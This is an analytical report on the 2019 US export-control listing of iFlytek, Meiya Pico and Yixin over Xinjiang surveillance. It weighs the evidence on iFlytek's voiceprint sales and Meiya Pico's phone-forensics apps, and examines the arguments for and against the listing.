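# iFlytek, Meiya Pico and Yixin in the 2019 Xinjiang sanctions

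## The October 2019 listing and the arguments for and against it

On 7 October 2019 the United States Department of Commerce announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List of foreign parties, to whom nobody may send US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The measure took effect two days later. Twenty of the organisations were police bodies in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, and eight were companies. Five of the companies (Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu) make cameras or face-recognition software, and they have received most of the attention since.

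The other three work in different fields. iFlytek, of Hefei in Anhui province, makes technology for speech recognition (turning speech into text) and speaker recognition (judging who is talking by comparing voiceprints, which are numerical records of a voice's features). Xiamen Meiya Pico specialises in phone forensics, which means extracting and searching data from a phone that an investigator holds. Yixin Science and Technology, with addresses in Urumqi and Beijing, is more obscure. Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* (2019) describes it as a nanotechnology company, but the Commerce Department did not describe its business.

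The listing came amid the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, put the number held in camps since April 2017 at more than 1.5 million; Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, said over one million. Beijing at first denied that the camps existed and in 2019 began to describe them as boarding schools for vocational training. Surveillance contributed to the detentions. Police searched phones for religious and political material, and people handed over their passwords because refusing could itself send them to a camp, according to the anthropologist Darren Byler, who interviewed a former security officer. In a later round of listings in December 2020, Washington also accused Chinese firms of collecting genetic data abusively.

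### What the listing does

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the October 2019 rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The 20 police bodies listed in the rule are the public security bureau (the police authority) for the whole region, 18 bureaus below it and the Xinjiang Police College.

The Bureau required a licence for every item "subject to" the US export regulations whenever any of the 28 organisations was the buyer, an intermediate consignee or the end user. These items are, broadly, American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made products with enough American content. They include ordinary commercial items that need no licence for most other customers. As the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) pointed out, the duty falls on any supplier, American or not, so a distributor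 in Singapore that resells an American chip to iFlytek needs a licence just as the manufacturer does.

Most applications face a presumption of denial: officials refuse the licence unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it. The Bureau reviews applications case by case for a short list of product codes, mainly protective gear and equipment for detecting explosives and hazardous agents, along with some consumer and medical items that protect against chemical or biological agents. It also withdrew all licence exceptions, the standing permissions that let exporters ship certain items without applying. Goods already on their way to port on 9 October could continue.

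A presumption of denial is weaker than a ban, since exporters "can always apply for a license", according to Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) guidance. The regulations also contain harsher terms than these firms received. eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy*, the government's consolidated text of the rules, lists a flat "policy of denial" for some later additions, such as the server maker Nettrix in 2025. For Huawei's affiliates, it also cites a provision that extends US control to certain products made abroad. The 2019 entries for iFlytek, Meiya Pico and Yixin contain neither the flat policy of denial nor the provision on foreign-made products.

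People often call the measure a sanction, but it differs from the Treasury Department's blocking sanctions, which bar Americans from dealing with the target at all and freeze any of its property in American hands. iFlytek's bank accounts stayed open after it was placed on the Entity List. An American could also still lawfully buy an iFlytek translator, because the rule restricts only what can be supplied to a listed company. Import bans over Xinjiang are based on other laws, as are the blocking sanctions that the Treasury placed on the regional public security bureau in July 2020 and its 2021 restriction on American investment in Meiya Pico.

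The October 2019 rule also used the Entity List in a new way. The list was created in 1997 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Baker McKenzie thought the Xinjiang additions were apparently the first against companies accused of human rights violations that did not otherwise involve US-controlled items. The Bureau could list a company because its conduct ran against US foreign policy interests, without showing that an American component had ended up in a Xinjiang police station.

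### Subsidiaries, and whether the firms are still listed

An Entity List entry consists of a name, sometimes some aliases, and one or more addresses. Meiya Pico's entry lists its headquarters in Xiamen and offices in Kashgar and Urumqi. Yixin's has four aliases. iFlytek's has one name and one address, in Hefei. A separate test, which the Bureau has changed twice, determines how much of the rest of a corporate group an entry covers.

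Until September 2025 the Bureau applied a "legally distinct" standard. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that the restrictions covered a listed company's branches, even those trading under another name, but not a subsidiary that was a separate legal person, unless the Bureau had listed it too. A separately incorporated iFlytek subsidiary could therefore still buy American parts for its own use, provided that iFlytek was neither a party to the deal nor the real end user. The exact name in an entry mattered a good deal under this standard. The 2019 rule listed "Sense Time", but the entry now names Beijing Sensetime Technology Development, one company in the group.

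The Bureau came to regard this as a loophole, because a listed firm could set up a new company and buy through it until officials found and listed that company too. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, automatically extended the same restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. Their holdings were added together, so if iFlytek owned 30 per cent of a joint venture and Meiya Pico 25 per cent (an invented example), the venture would be covered. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers and were liable even for honest mistakes. A large minority stake did not trigger the restrictions but counted as a warning sign that called for further checks.

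The rule was in force for six weeks. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, Washington agreed to suspend it as part of an exchange of trade concessions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 and provided for its automatic return a year later. The Bureau expected the pause to spare exporters only 245 licence applications across all listed parties. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. On the day the extension took effect, China announced a two-month extension of its own suspended controls on 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls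 on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). In December 2026, the old standard therefore applies, and legally separate subsidiaries of the three firms are restricted only if the Bureau has listed them by name.

*U.S. Sanctions Tracker*, a page of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, a Washington advocacy group, showed all three firms on the list when Irwin and Greve last updated it in July 2025. SpyLedger, an online tracker of surveillance vendors, also shows iFlytek's listing as active. Removal is hard because the committee that controls the list, with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. All three firms very likely remain listed in December 2026, though the July 2025 tracker is the most recent direct confirmation for Meiya Pico and Yixin.

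### The US government's case

In 2019 the Bureau said that the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the companies were "enabling" those activities. It described all 28 entities as "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the purpose was to keep American technology from being used "to repress defenseless minority populations".

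There is a good argument behind the word "enabling". Police who want to search phones on the street, or to recognise a voice among a great many recordings, need someone to build and install the system, train people to use it and keep it running. A supplier that does this for the Xinjiang police while the camps are filling is doing more than selling office equipment. It is also easier to reach than the police, who buy little from abroad under their own names. Advocates of the listing added that it might change behaviour. Radio Free Asia quoted Sophie Richardson, then China director of Human Rights Watch, who hoped that other governments would follow and that the pressure would reach officials and companies.

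The measure's modest legal effect also supports the government's case. A foreign company has no right to buy American technology, and the listing takes away nothing the company already owns. The Bureau's stated aim was to review shipments before they left, so that American items would not be used against Uyghurs. On this view, prevention makes it reasonable to act on a well-founded suspicion without waiting for the kind of proof a criminal court would require.

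The listing's weak point is that the published text contains little about any one company. The same sentence covers Hikvision, a very large maker of cameras, and Yixin, about which almost nothing is public. The Bureau did not name a contract, a product or a police customer. The entries for four of the eight companies, including Meiya Pico and Yixin, give a Xinjiang address, but iFlytek's does not. An address is some evidence of business in the region, but it does not show who the customers were. The rule therefore establishes what the US government asserted in 2019, but support for the assertion has to come from other sources.

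### Beijing's reply

At a briefing on 8 October 2019, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Geng Shuang said the decision "seriously violates the basic norms governing international relations", interfered in China's internal affairs and damaged its interests, according to Radio Free Asia. Geng called the accusations of abuse "made-up pretexts" for interference, said policy in Xinjiang aimed to eradicate extremism and terrorism, and demanded that Washington withdraw the listing.

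In its strongest form, the argument against the listing is that policing Xinjiang is a matter for the Chinese state, that the state faces a real threat of terrorism there, and that a company that sells lawful equipment to a lawful police force has done nothing wrong. On this view, a foreign government has no standing to punish such a sale, least of all through a committee of its own officials, in a rule exempt from public comment, without publishing its evidence.

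The announcement also came days before Chinese and American negotiators were to meet in Washington over their trade war, and the United States has since used the list more openly as a bargaining counter. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade exchange, and in June 2026 Reuters reported that it had held off listing the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to avoid raising tensions. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, welcomed the reported pause and carried the foreign ministry's standing objection that Washington overstretches "national security" to contain Chinese companies. That objection only partly fits the 2019 listing, because the Bureau based that decision on foreign policy interests.

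All this is fair evidence that trade diplomacy affects who goes on the list and when, but it is irrelevant to whether a given company equipped the Xinjiang police. In the remarks that Radio Free Asia reported, Geng disputed the abuses and the right to judge them but did not address the companies' dealings. Beijing's account of the campaign is also hard to trust because it changed its story about the camps.

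### Byler's case for one set of rules

Darren Byler, then a researcher at the University of Colorado, accepts most of the factual charge against Meiya Pico but thinks the American response misses the larger problem. In Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Police Target Muslim Minorities Using Digital Forensics*, an interview with the broadcaster's Mandarin service, Byler answered Beijing's defence by arguing that phone searches in Xinjiang flag normal expressions of Islam, such as an Arabic greeting or a picture of the Koran, which have nothing to do with terrorism. Byler also said that American police departments use comparable tools, such as Clearview, which lets police search for a face among images scraped from social media. Byler wants a global "cyber court or legal system" that would regulate all such companies equally.

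The practical part of the argument is that an export ban hurts a company only to the extent that it depends on American suppliers. Byler's impression, which is not backed by sales figures, was that Meiya Pico had begun to use the listing in its marketing as a sign that its products were good enough to worry Washington. The other part is about fairness. If the wrong is searching people's private lives without safeguards, a vendor's nationality should not decide whether it is held responsible.

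The comparison with Clearview is looser than Byler suggests. Searching scraped photographs differs from copying the contents of a phone, and few things in American policing resemble being sent to a camp over a greeting. Byler would probably grant the second point, since the interview focuses so much on people who lack civil rights protections. A bigger problem is that no such court exists, and Washington and Beijing would both have to submit their own police suppliers to it. Equal rules would not necessarily help the listed firms either, because a court that judged vendors by what their tools did to people might well restrict Meiya Pico along with some American companies.

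### What divides them

Much of the disagreement is about whether a particular company supplied the Xinjiang police. Tenders, contracts and the company's own announcements can show whether it did. For the US government, such a sale is most of the case for listing the company, but it matters little to Beijing, which regards the sale as legitimate.

Establishing what the product was used for is harder, and both the charge of enabling abuse and Byler's argument depend on it. A purchase record can show that a police bureau bought a voiceprint system or a phone scanner, but it will rarely show whose voice or phone it was used on, or what happened to that person afterwards. That requires witnesses, leaked files or an examination of the software.

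The legal threshold for a listing is only "reasonable cause to believe", and officials do not have to publish the evidence that met it. The October 2019 rule serves both as a restriction on buying from America and as a public finding that the companies helped to run a system of mass detention. People who see it as a trade restriction will find the threshold acceptable, but those who see it as a public finding will want to see the evidence.

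## iFlytek: voiceprint systems sold to Xinjiang police

In May 2016, police in Kashgar, a city in southern Xinjiang, issued a notice naming an iFlytek subsidiary as the sole supplier of 25 voiceprint collection systems. The notice is the strongest public evidence of the company's business with the region's police. Its importance depends on what such systems can do with a voice and how often they identify the wrong person.

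### How speaker recognition works and errs

To make a voiceprint, an officer records someone talking. Software cuts the recording into slices of about a fortieth of a second and measures the sound energy in each slice at different frequencies. These measurements depend on the words spoken, the size and shape of the speaker's throat, mouth and nose, and the speaker's habits of pronunciation. A statistical model, now usually a neural network trained on recordings of thousands of people, condenses them into a list of a few hundred numbers that keeps what is typical of the speaker and as little as possible of what was said. Chinese police store the voiceprint under the person's identity number, which is also linked to their records of the person's ethnicity, home address and hotel stays, according to a 2017 investigation by Human Rights Watch.

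To find the voice again, the software reduces a new recording to a list of numbers in the same way and scores how similar the two lists are. One common score treats each list as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and around 0 if they are unrelated. The operator sets a threshold, and the system reports a match when the score exceeds it. Any threshold produces some errors, because people sound different when they are ill, upset or on a poor line, and some strangers sound alike. Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more of the targets.

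Even a good voiceprint system produces mostly false alarms when it searches many calls for a few people. Suppose, as an illustration, that police scan 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 are by people on a watchlist. If the system recognises 95 per cent of the targets' calls and wrongly matches 1 per cent of everyone else's, it produces 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. In general, if p is the share of calls made by targets, h the hit rate and f the false-match rate, the share of alerts that are correct is hp / (hp + f(1 − p)). When p is this small, the false-match rate matters far more than the hit rate. Cutting the false-match rate to 0.01 per cent would reduce the false alerts to about 100, but about half of the alerts would still be wrong.

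A match is much more reliable when police already have a handful of suspects. If one of five people certainly made a call, a match by the original system (95 per cent hits, 1 per cent false matches) identifies the right person about 96 times in 100. The same software can therefore provide useful evidence in a kidnapping case but be dangerous when police run it across a whole phone network, unless someone checks each alert carefully. In Xinjiang a person had little chance to contest a mistake, since the camps held people without trial.

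A speech recognition expert who spoke anonymously to Human Rights Watch estimated that a system could search at most 50 phone lines at once for one voice. If so, police could not have scanned every call in a region in 2017. But the estimate depends on computing capacity, which has since become much cheaper, so it is a poor guide to what police can do now. Human Rights Watch also urged companies to enter their surveillance products in public accuracy tests that cover minority languages. Such tests would be useful because a model trained mostly on Mandarin speakers may be worse at telling Uyghur voices apart. No error rates for the equipment in Xinjiang appear to be public.

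### The national database and iFlytek's part in it

The Ministry of Public Security began building a national voice database in 2012 and chose Anhui, iFlytek's home province, as one of the pilots. By 2015 the Anhui police had collected 70,000 voice samples. This was small compared with China's national police databases, which held more than one billion faces and DNA samples from 40 million people.

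Police bureaus in Xinjiang bought voice collection systems in 2016, following an official notice on gathering three-dimensional portraits, voice patterns and DNA. One local police station reported that its front-line officers had monthly quotas for biometric collection. Human Rights Watch described iFlytek as the "designated supplier" of the systems that the Xinjiang and Anhui bureaus bought.

Much of Human Rights Watch's other evidence came from iFlytek's own website. The company wrote that it had helped the ministry build the national database and had set up a voice technology laboratory with the ministry's forensics centre. It said the laboratory had helped solve cases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Gansu and Anhui. It also advertised software for spotting keywords in speech, for "public security" and "national defense" purposes, but did not say which keywords. iFlytek may have exaggerated its importance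 in these advertisements, but a company has little reason to invent a laboratory shared with the police.

iFlytek's website said the company could develop systems for Uyghur and Tibetan. This is weaker evidence, because it shows what iFlytek was offering but not that anyone bought it. Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek's chairman and a member of China's legislature, was more direct about the purpose of voice databases. At the legislature's 2014 session, he urged the authorities to build the voice database faster and to use big data against terrorism.

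### The Kashgar tender and the prison agreement

*Risky partner*, an investigation for Reuters (Harney, 2019), reported that Kashgar's public security bureau published a procurement announcement for 25 voiceprint systems on 13 May 2016. The supplier was iFlytek Intelligent Information Technology, a wholly owned subsidiary of iFlytek. The 2019 Entity List entry does not name the subsidiary, which matters under the current treatment of subsidiaries. Neither iFlytek nor the Xinjiang authorities would confirm whether the systems were delivered.

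A year later, on 3 May 2017, another subsidiary signed a "strategic cooperation framework agreement" with Xinjiang's prison administration bureau. Harney found it on one of iFlytek's blogs. The agreement covered interpreting and translating speech and judicial documents, and Harney's account of it does not mention voiceprints. Translation could help Uyghur-speaking prisoners follow the proceedings, or help guards who speak only Mandarin monitor what prisoners tell each other. A framework agreement is usually a statement of intent, and purchases are left to later contracts. This one shows that iFlytek wanted the region's prisons as customers at about the time the camps were filling, but it shows little about what the company supplied to them.

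Besides the Kashgar order, Harney found 31 documents from 2014 to 2018 in which the same subsidiary, sometimes under an earlier name, supplied voiceprint products or services to 25 police departments and the Ministry of Public Security. Most of the documents came from police in Anhui. Reuters tried to contact all 25 departments. Eight of them, as well as the ministry, confirmed past or current use of the technology. Nine could not be reached, five knew nothing of the contracts or were unsure, and three declined to comment. A police official in Jixi county, Anhui, said that the equipment his department bought in 2015 was still in use, and that suspects had to give a voiceprint on entering the area where officers process cases.

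These confirmations make it more likely that the Kashgar order was also delivered, since iFlytek was supplying such systems to police elsewhere, but they don't prove it. The tender's date weakens it as evidence of complicity in the detentions, because the police placed the order almost a year before the mass detentions began in April 2017. It matters more whether iFlytek kept maintaining or supplying systems in Xinjiang after that, but no published document shows whether it did.

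### Use in Xinjiang

The closest thing to evidence that the police used these systems is testimony. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that in May 2018 she and a colleague had interviewed people whom the Xinjiang police had brought in and asked to sing, tell a story or read aloud from a newspaper while a machine apparently recorded them. Police would collect voiceprints this way, and the accounts are consistent with the purchase records. But the witnesses could not identify the machine, and iFlytek declined to say whether it was one of its own. Other firms also work on voiceprint technology, including Meiya Pico, which has a patent.

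Neither Human Rights Watch nor Reuters traced a detention to a voiceprint match, and no later investigation seems to have done so. The closest claim comes from iFlytek itself, which said that its joint laboratory had helped solve cases in Xinjiang but did not say what the cases were or what happened to the suspects. The lack of a traced case is weak evidence that there were none, because a person detained after a voice match would probably never learn the reason and may not know that the police have a recording. Still, the public evidence does not establish that iFlytek's software sent people to the camps.

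### Is it ordinary policing?

A defender of iFlytek could say that comparing voices is routine detective work. Chinese media, citing the government, credit the technique with solving cases of phone fraud, drug trafficking, kidnapping and blackmail. American authorities also use it to monitor prison calls, Australia uses it to verify people who call its social services, and the Spanish police hold more than 3,500 voice samples. Phone fraud harms ordinary people, and a recording is often the main evidence the police have.

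The comparison with Spain is of limited help to iFlytek because the Spanish samples come from people convicted of crimes. In Xinjiang, anyone applying for a passport had to give the police a voice sample. In the city of Bole, an office that manages migrants from elsewhere in China listed 14 new voice collection systems in its 2016 annual report, as part of an effort to gather more information on them. Police in Zhengzhou, far outside the region, reported in 2017 that they had collected voice samples from Uyghur migrants. Human Rights Watch did not identify the supplier in the Bole or Zhengzhou cases, and the migrants in Bole would not all have been Uyghurs. But none of these people had to be suspected of anything, so it is hard to describe the collection as criminal investigation.

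Human Rights Watch thought that collecting biometrics from migrants might be unlawful in China too. The country's Criminal Procedure Law appears to limit the collection of biological samples to people connected with a specific criminal case, and provincial rules let officials gather "basic data" on migrants without explicitly mentioning biometrics.

Fraud control is another way the technology can spread. In February 2017 the Chinese news site The Paper reported that a system installed by iFlytek and a telecommunications company had recognised a scammer's voice as the caller talked a woman in Huainan, Anhui, through a money transfer. The system alerted the police, who cut the line. To detect scammers this way, the system has to compare voices on live calls, including calls by people who have done nothing wrong. How well those people are protected depends on whose voices the rules allow on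 the watchlist. Chinese investigators can tap phones in serious cases with the approval of their own superiors, without a court warrant. Official reports list "stability maintenance", a term that often covers the suppression of peaceful dissent, among the intended uses of voice matching.

I find the ordinary-policing defence fairly good for Jixi and poor for Xinjiang.

### What iFlytek has said

iFlytek has said very little. Human Rights Watch wrote to the company on 2 August 2017, asking about its dealings with the ministry, its monitoring system and whether it had a human rights policy, and had received no answer when it published. In 2019 iFlytek declined to discuss its business with security agencies in Xinjiang or elsewhere, telling Reuters only that "some of the cooperation and content relates to security matters" and that it was a "socially responsible company". It did not deny the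 Kashgar order or the prison agreement. Confidentiality may well bind a police supplier in China, so silence is not an admission, but it leaves the purchase records uncontradicted.

The October 2019 listing does not seem to have produced a fuller account of iFlytek's work in Xinjiang. Within months the company was promoting more voice technology for the police. Biometric Update's *iFLyTek develops voice recognition for law enforcement*, relaying a report in Nikkei Asian Review, described a system for recognising phone scammers that iFlytek had been testing since 2018. Fu Zhonghua, deputy head of iFlytek's research centre, expected it to run nationwide in two to three years.

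### The MIT partnership

American universities had been taking iFlytek's money for some years before the listing. The most prominent agreement was a five-year research agreement with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, signed in June 2018 by Liu Qingfeng and Daniela Rus, the director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. MIT announced it in the MIT News article *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek*. iFlytek helped pay for three projects, on AI in health care, speech recognition and more human-like AI.

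When Reuters asked about Xinjiang a year later, the laboratory said it had considered the concerns and decided to continue because the researchers could publish all their results openly and did not expect immediate applications. Two of the researchers said iFlytek had not interfered with their work, and one of them, Randall Davis, added that the company had no exclusive access to the results. Reuters found no evidence that any university had directly helped to create iFlytek's technology or had intended its work for Xinjiang. This answers the charge of building surveillance tools, but not the question of whether MIT should lend its name to a police supplier. Open publication is also a limited safeguard, since iFlytek could read the speech research too.

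In April 2019 MIT stopped taking on or renewing projects with Huawei and ZTE because of federal investigations into sanctions violations, the South China Morning Post reported. After the October listing the university began to reconsider its ties with SenseTime, according to TechNode (2019). In November Michael Kratsios, the White House technology chief, travelled to Boston to warn against dealings with listed companies.

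MIT ended its agreement with iFlytek in February 2020, after a review under tighter guidelines for Chinese funding, and Wired reported the decision that April. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Kratsios thanked MIT for "standing up for American values", and that iFlytek did not reply to an email. Some students and staff had opposed the partnership. Maria Zuber, MIT's vice-president for research, said that the university took concerns about national security, economic security and human rights seriously, but she did not say which of them had led to the decision. The decision therefore reflects MIT's tolerance for risk and provides no further evidence about iFlytek's activities in Kashgar.

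Other universities had smaller agreements with iFlytek. Rutgers Business School accepted $1 million from the company in 2017 for a data laboratory. The two sides ended the agreement in February 2019, months before the listing, without giving a reason. York University in Toronto, which took $1.5 million in 2015, told Reuters that it had not known about the company's business in Xinjiang.

### Police and court business since the listing

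iFlytek still works for China's police and courts. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, call it a major provider of language-model systems for criminal justice. Their main example is Shanghai's 206 System, which iFlytek developed and which brings together case data from police, prosecutors and courts. The system checks whether evidence is complete, and it also advises on whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how dangerous he or she is to society. Shanghai's high court was still paying an iFlytek subsidiary to maintain it in August 2025.

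Two academics with inside access found that the system draws on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended, but not how accurate it was or what data it used. By October 2024, iFlytek's language model, Spark, was running in 89 judicial bodies, 28 of them courts. iFlytek also built a case-handling system that Anhui launched in April 2025.

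Ryan and colleagues worry that software trained on past cases will reproduce the state's bias against Uyghurs. This is reasonable, but they don't measure whether it happens, and their examples of iFlytek's court systems come from Shanghai and Anhui. The sources they cite for iFlytek's role in mass surveillance date largely from 2019 and 2020. Their chapter on monitoring speech in Uyghur and other minority languages covers state-funded research centres at Minzu University in Beijing and does not link that work to iFlytek. The recent evidence therefore shows that iFlytek is deeply involved in the Chinese justice system, but adds almost nothing about Xinjiang.

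### Chips

Large language models need far more computing power than voiceprint systems, so a ban on American chips should affect them more. iFlytek has turned to Chinese hardware. It trained Spark X2.5 entirely on Huawei chips, according to Dobler's *iFlytek Spark X2.5* (2026). In October 2026 it released a successor, Spark-X2.6, with 293 billion parameters, and deployed it on a cluster of 10,000 Chinese processor cards, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026). Liu said the company had overcome a bottleneck in training models for long tasks on domestic chips. In June, Feng had written in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (2026) that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at running finished models but struggling with training.

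The listing has not stopped iFlytek from building large models, though it may have made that work slower or more expensive. Liu conceded in China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026) that the United States still leads in computing infrastructure. In the same interview, Liu said iFlytek's system can train on Nvidia's platforms as well as Chinese ones. This compatibility is a selling point for customers abroad, who can buy Nvidia chips freely, but it does not show that iFlytek has any.

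A listed body could still get them. The National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, also under US sanctions, was still obtaining Nvidia products in November 2026, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). No comparable evidence about iFlytek has come to light.

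## Meiya Pico: phone searches in Xinjiang and beyond

Meiya Pico's software is easier to examine than iFlytek's because police have left copies of it on people's phones. In June 2019, Chinese internet users began asking about an app called MFSocket that officers had installed on their phones. Researchers have since analyzed both MFSocket and Massistant, its presumed successor, and explained in some detail how police copy a phone's contents. The evidence that the company equipped police in Xinjiang comes instead mainly from the press, a former police assistant and the US government.

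### How police copy a phone

Lookout (2025), a mobile security company, published the fullest analysis of the two apps. Neither works remotely, so police need physical access to the phone. An officer connects it to a police computer or a forensic machine, which installs the app. When the app opens, it requests access to the phone's location, text messages, images, audio, contacts and calling functions. Once someone has approved the requests, the officer doesn't need to do anything else on the phone.

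The app then opens port 10102, a numbered channel inside the phone. The desktop program probably connects to this port and reads the data through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool that lets developers control a phone from a computer. Anyone who tries to close Massistant sees a warning that it is in "get data" mode and that leaving will cause an error.

Massistant should delete itself when the officer unplugs the phone, but this must sometimes fail, because people have found it afterwards. A leftover copy is good evidence that police have searched the phone. Lookout saw no sign that the app can send data anywhere once the phone is disconnected from the police computer, so it does not keep spying on the owner. Researchers have found other software that does keep spying on phones returned by Chinese police.

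Massistant is harder to obstruct than MFSocket. A feature its developers called "AutoClick" uses Android's accessibility services, which are meant for people with disabilities, to press "allow" when the phone's security software shows a warning. The latest version Lookout obtained can also connect over Wi-Fi and download more files to the phone. MFSocket could already collect data from the messaging app Telegram, and Massistant added Signal and Letstalk, a Taiwanese chat app. Signal encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but this gives little protection if an officer has one of the phones unlocked.

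Both apps are for Android. The Hacker News pointed out that pictures on the company's website show iPhones attached to its forensic equipment, so the company can probably read iPhones too.

### The link to Meiya Pico

In 2019, the French security researcher Baptiste Robert found Meiya Pico's name on the digital certificate used to sign the MFSocket app. Android requires developers to sign their apps with such a certificate but does not check that the name on it is genuine, so the name alone does not prove that Meiya Pico made the app.

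The journalist Muyi Xiao found a Meiya Pico troubleshooting guide that makes a forgery very unlikely. According to the guide, three of the firm's phone forensics products install MFSocket during evidence collection. Their model numbers match equipment that the company advertises on its website.

The case for linking Massistant to Meiya Pico depends more on the code. Most of Lookout's samples carry a certificate with Meiya Pico's name. Massistant and MFSocket also have the same icon, use the same port and share much of their code, and Massistant still contains a file called "mfsocket.xml". Lookout suggests, with low confidence, that Massistant replaced MFSocket around April 2020, when Meiya Pico announced a new generation of the equipment. The oldest Massistant samples date from mid-2019.

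### Evidence from Xinjiang

*What you need to know about Meiya Pico* (Chen and Meng, 2019) reported that the complaints about MFSocket caused alarm because they suggested that police in parts of China outside Xinjiang were using it. One man wrote that an officer had installed it during a routine traffic stop. The complaints do not show that police used it in Xinjiang.

According to The Hacker News, The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2017 that Meiya Pico worked with police in Urumqi, the regional capital, to scan smartphones for terrorism-related content by plugging them into a handheld device. The report is useful partly because it came almost two years before the US listing, so it cannot have been based on the listing.

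A traveller's account supports the description of the searches. Reuters' *From laboratory in far west, China's surveillance state spreads quietly* (2018) reported that police in Urumqi stopped Filip Liu, a software developer from Beijing, as he got off a bus. They connected his iPhone to a portable machine that looked like a small computer, and said they were looking for "illegal information". Liu's description would fit equipment from more than one manufacturer.

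The most detailed testimony comes from Baimurat, a Kazakh who worked for the police in Qitai county and later escaped to Kazakhstan. Byler tells his story in the essay *The Xinjiang Data Police* (October 2020). Baimurat had a degree but no steady work when the county's public security bureau hired him as an assistant police officer around the end of 2016. At first he watched camera feeds. From about mid-2017, he and his colleagues used scanning tools called "counterterrorism swords" on the phones of people they stopped, and understood that they should pick out Muslims.

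A "sword", a phone-scanning device, took less than two minutes to check a phone's contents against as many as 53,000 files that the authorities had flagged as extremist or terrorist. It also searched chat histories and contacts. It reportedly found banned apps such as WhatsApp 90 per cent of the time, even when the owner had deleted them.

Byler told Radio Free Asia that when a phone scan came back with a red sign, police sent the person to a camp. One camp was a former middle school that the authorities had surrounded with an electric fence and watchtowers. Baimurat later had to shackle and hood detainees for a transfer of nearly 600 people. Police also detained his cousin, who had bought a second-hand phone without knowing that someone had used it to download a video of a Uyghur protest.

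This testimony goes further than anything public about iFlytek, because a former user of the equipment links its results to detentions. But it is one man's account, retold by one researcher. In the passages that Byler quotes, Baimurat describes what the devices did but does not mention Meiya Pico. Byler attributes the region's new forensic tools to "Meiya Pico and other companies", based on research with colleagues, so another firm may have made some of the devices.

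Byler also reports that each unit cost between $2,000 and $3,000, and that the Qitai authorities spent at least $65,000 on such systems in 2017 and another $22,000 in 2018. That would buy between 29 and 43 devices, a plausible number for one county. A contract naming the supplier would settle who made them, but Byler's essay does not cite one.

Lookout's findings cannot simply be applied to the scanner Byler described. Byler told Radio Free Asia that the scanner was an Android device resembling a phone, with a cable that connects it to the phone being inspected, whereas Lookout analysed apps that pass data to a desktop program. Byler's essay also says that Meiya Pico's systems "cracked the codes" of private messaging apps. Lookout describes a simpler method, in which the app uses permissions on a phone that is already unlocked.

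The Kashgar and Urumqi addresses in the Bureau of Industry and Security's entry for Meiya Pico are modest evidence that the firm supplied police in Xinjiang. The Urumqi office is in a commercial complex at 333 Qiantangjiang Road, and the regional public security bureau is at number 28 on the same road. Together with the Wall Street Journal's report and Byler's research, the addresses make it likely that the firm did supply them.

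### The Treasury's claims of 2021

On 16 December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in Meiya Pico and seven other technology companies. Its announcement, *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (2021), is more specific than the 2019 listing. In it, the Treasury accuses Meiya Pico of developing a phone-tracking app, helping to develop a translation tool for Uyghur, and making desktop software that Xinjiang residents had to download in 2018, but cites no evidence for these claims.

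The Treasury described an app for tracking images, audio, location data and messages on ordinary people's phones. This is almost certainly MFSocket or Massistant, since the description closely matches what Robert and Lookout found. "Track" is a poor word, though, because the app copies what is on the phone during a search and does not follow the owner afterwards.

The Uyghur tool is harder to assess. The Treasury said Meiya Pico worked with other organisations on software to transcribe and translate Uyghur, so that the authorities could scan devices for criminal content, but it did not name the partners or the product. The claim remains a government's assertion, but it is plausible because a scanner that only looks for copies of known files cannot interpret a new message or recording, and many officers in Xinjiang do not read Uyghur.

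One of Meiya Pico's patents describes a library of voiceprints to help police solve cases. As quoted by The Hacker News, it states that a voice "can uniquely determine the identity of a user", which is too confident because speaker recognition makes errors. The patent shows what Meiya Pico wanted to protect, but the company may never have sold such a system.

The claim about desktop software has the weakest support. The Record's *Treasury blacklists eight Chinese tech firms for their role in Uyghur surveillance* repeated it, relying only on the Treasury. Earlier reports include several parts of the story but do not link them to Meiya Pico.

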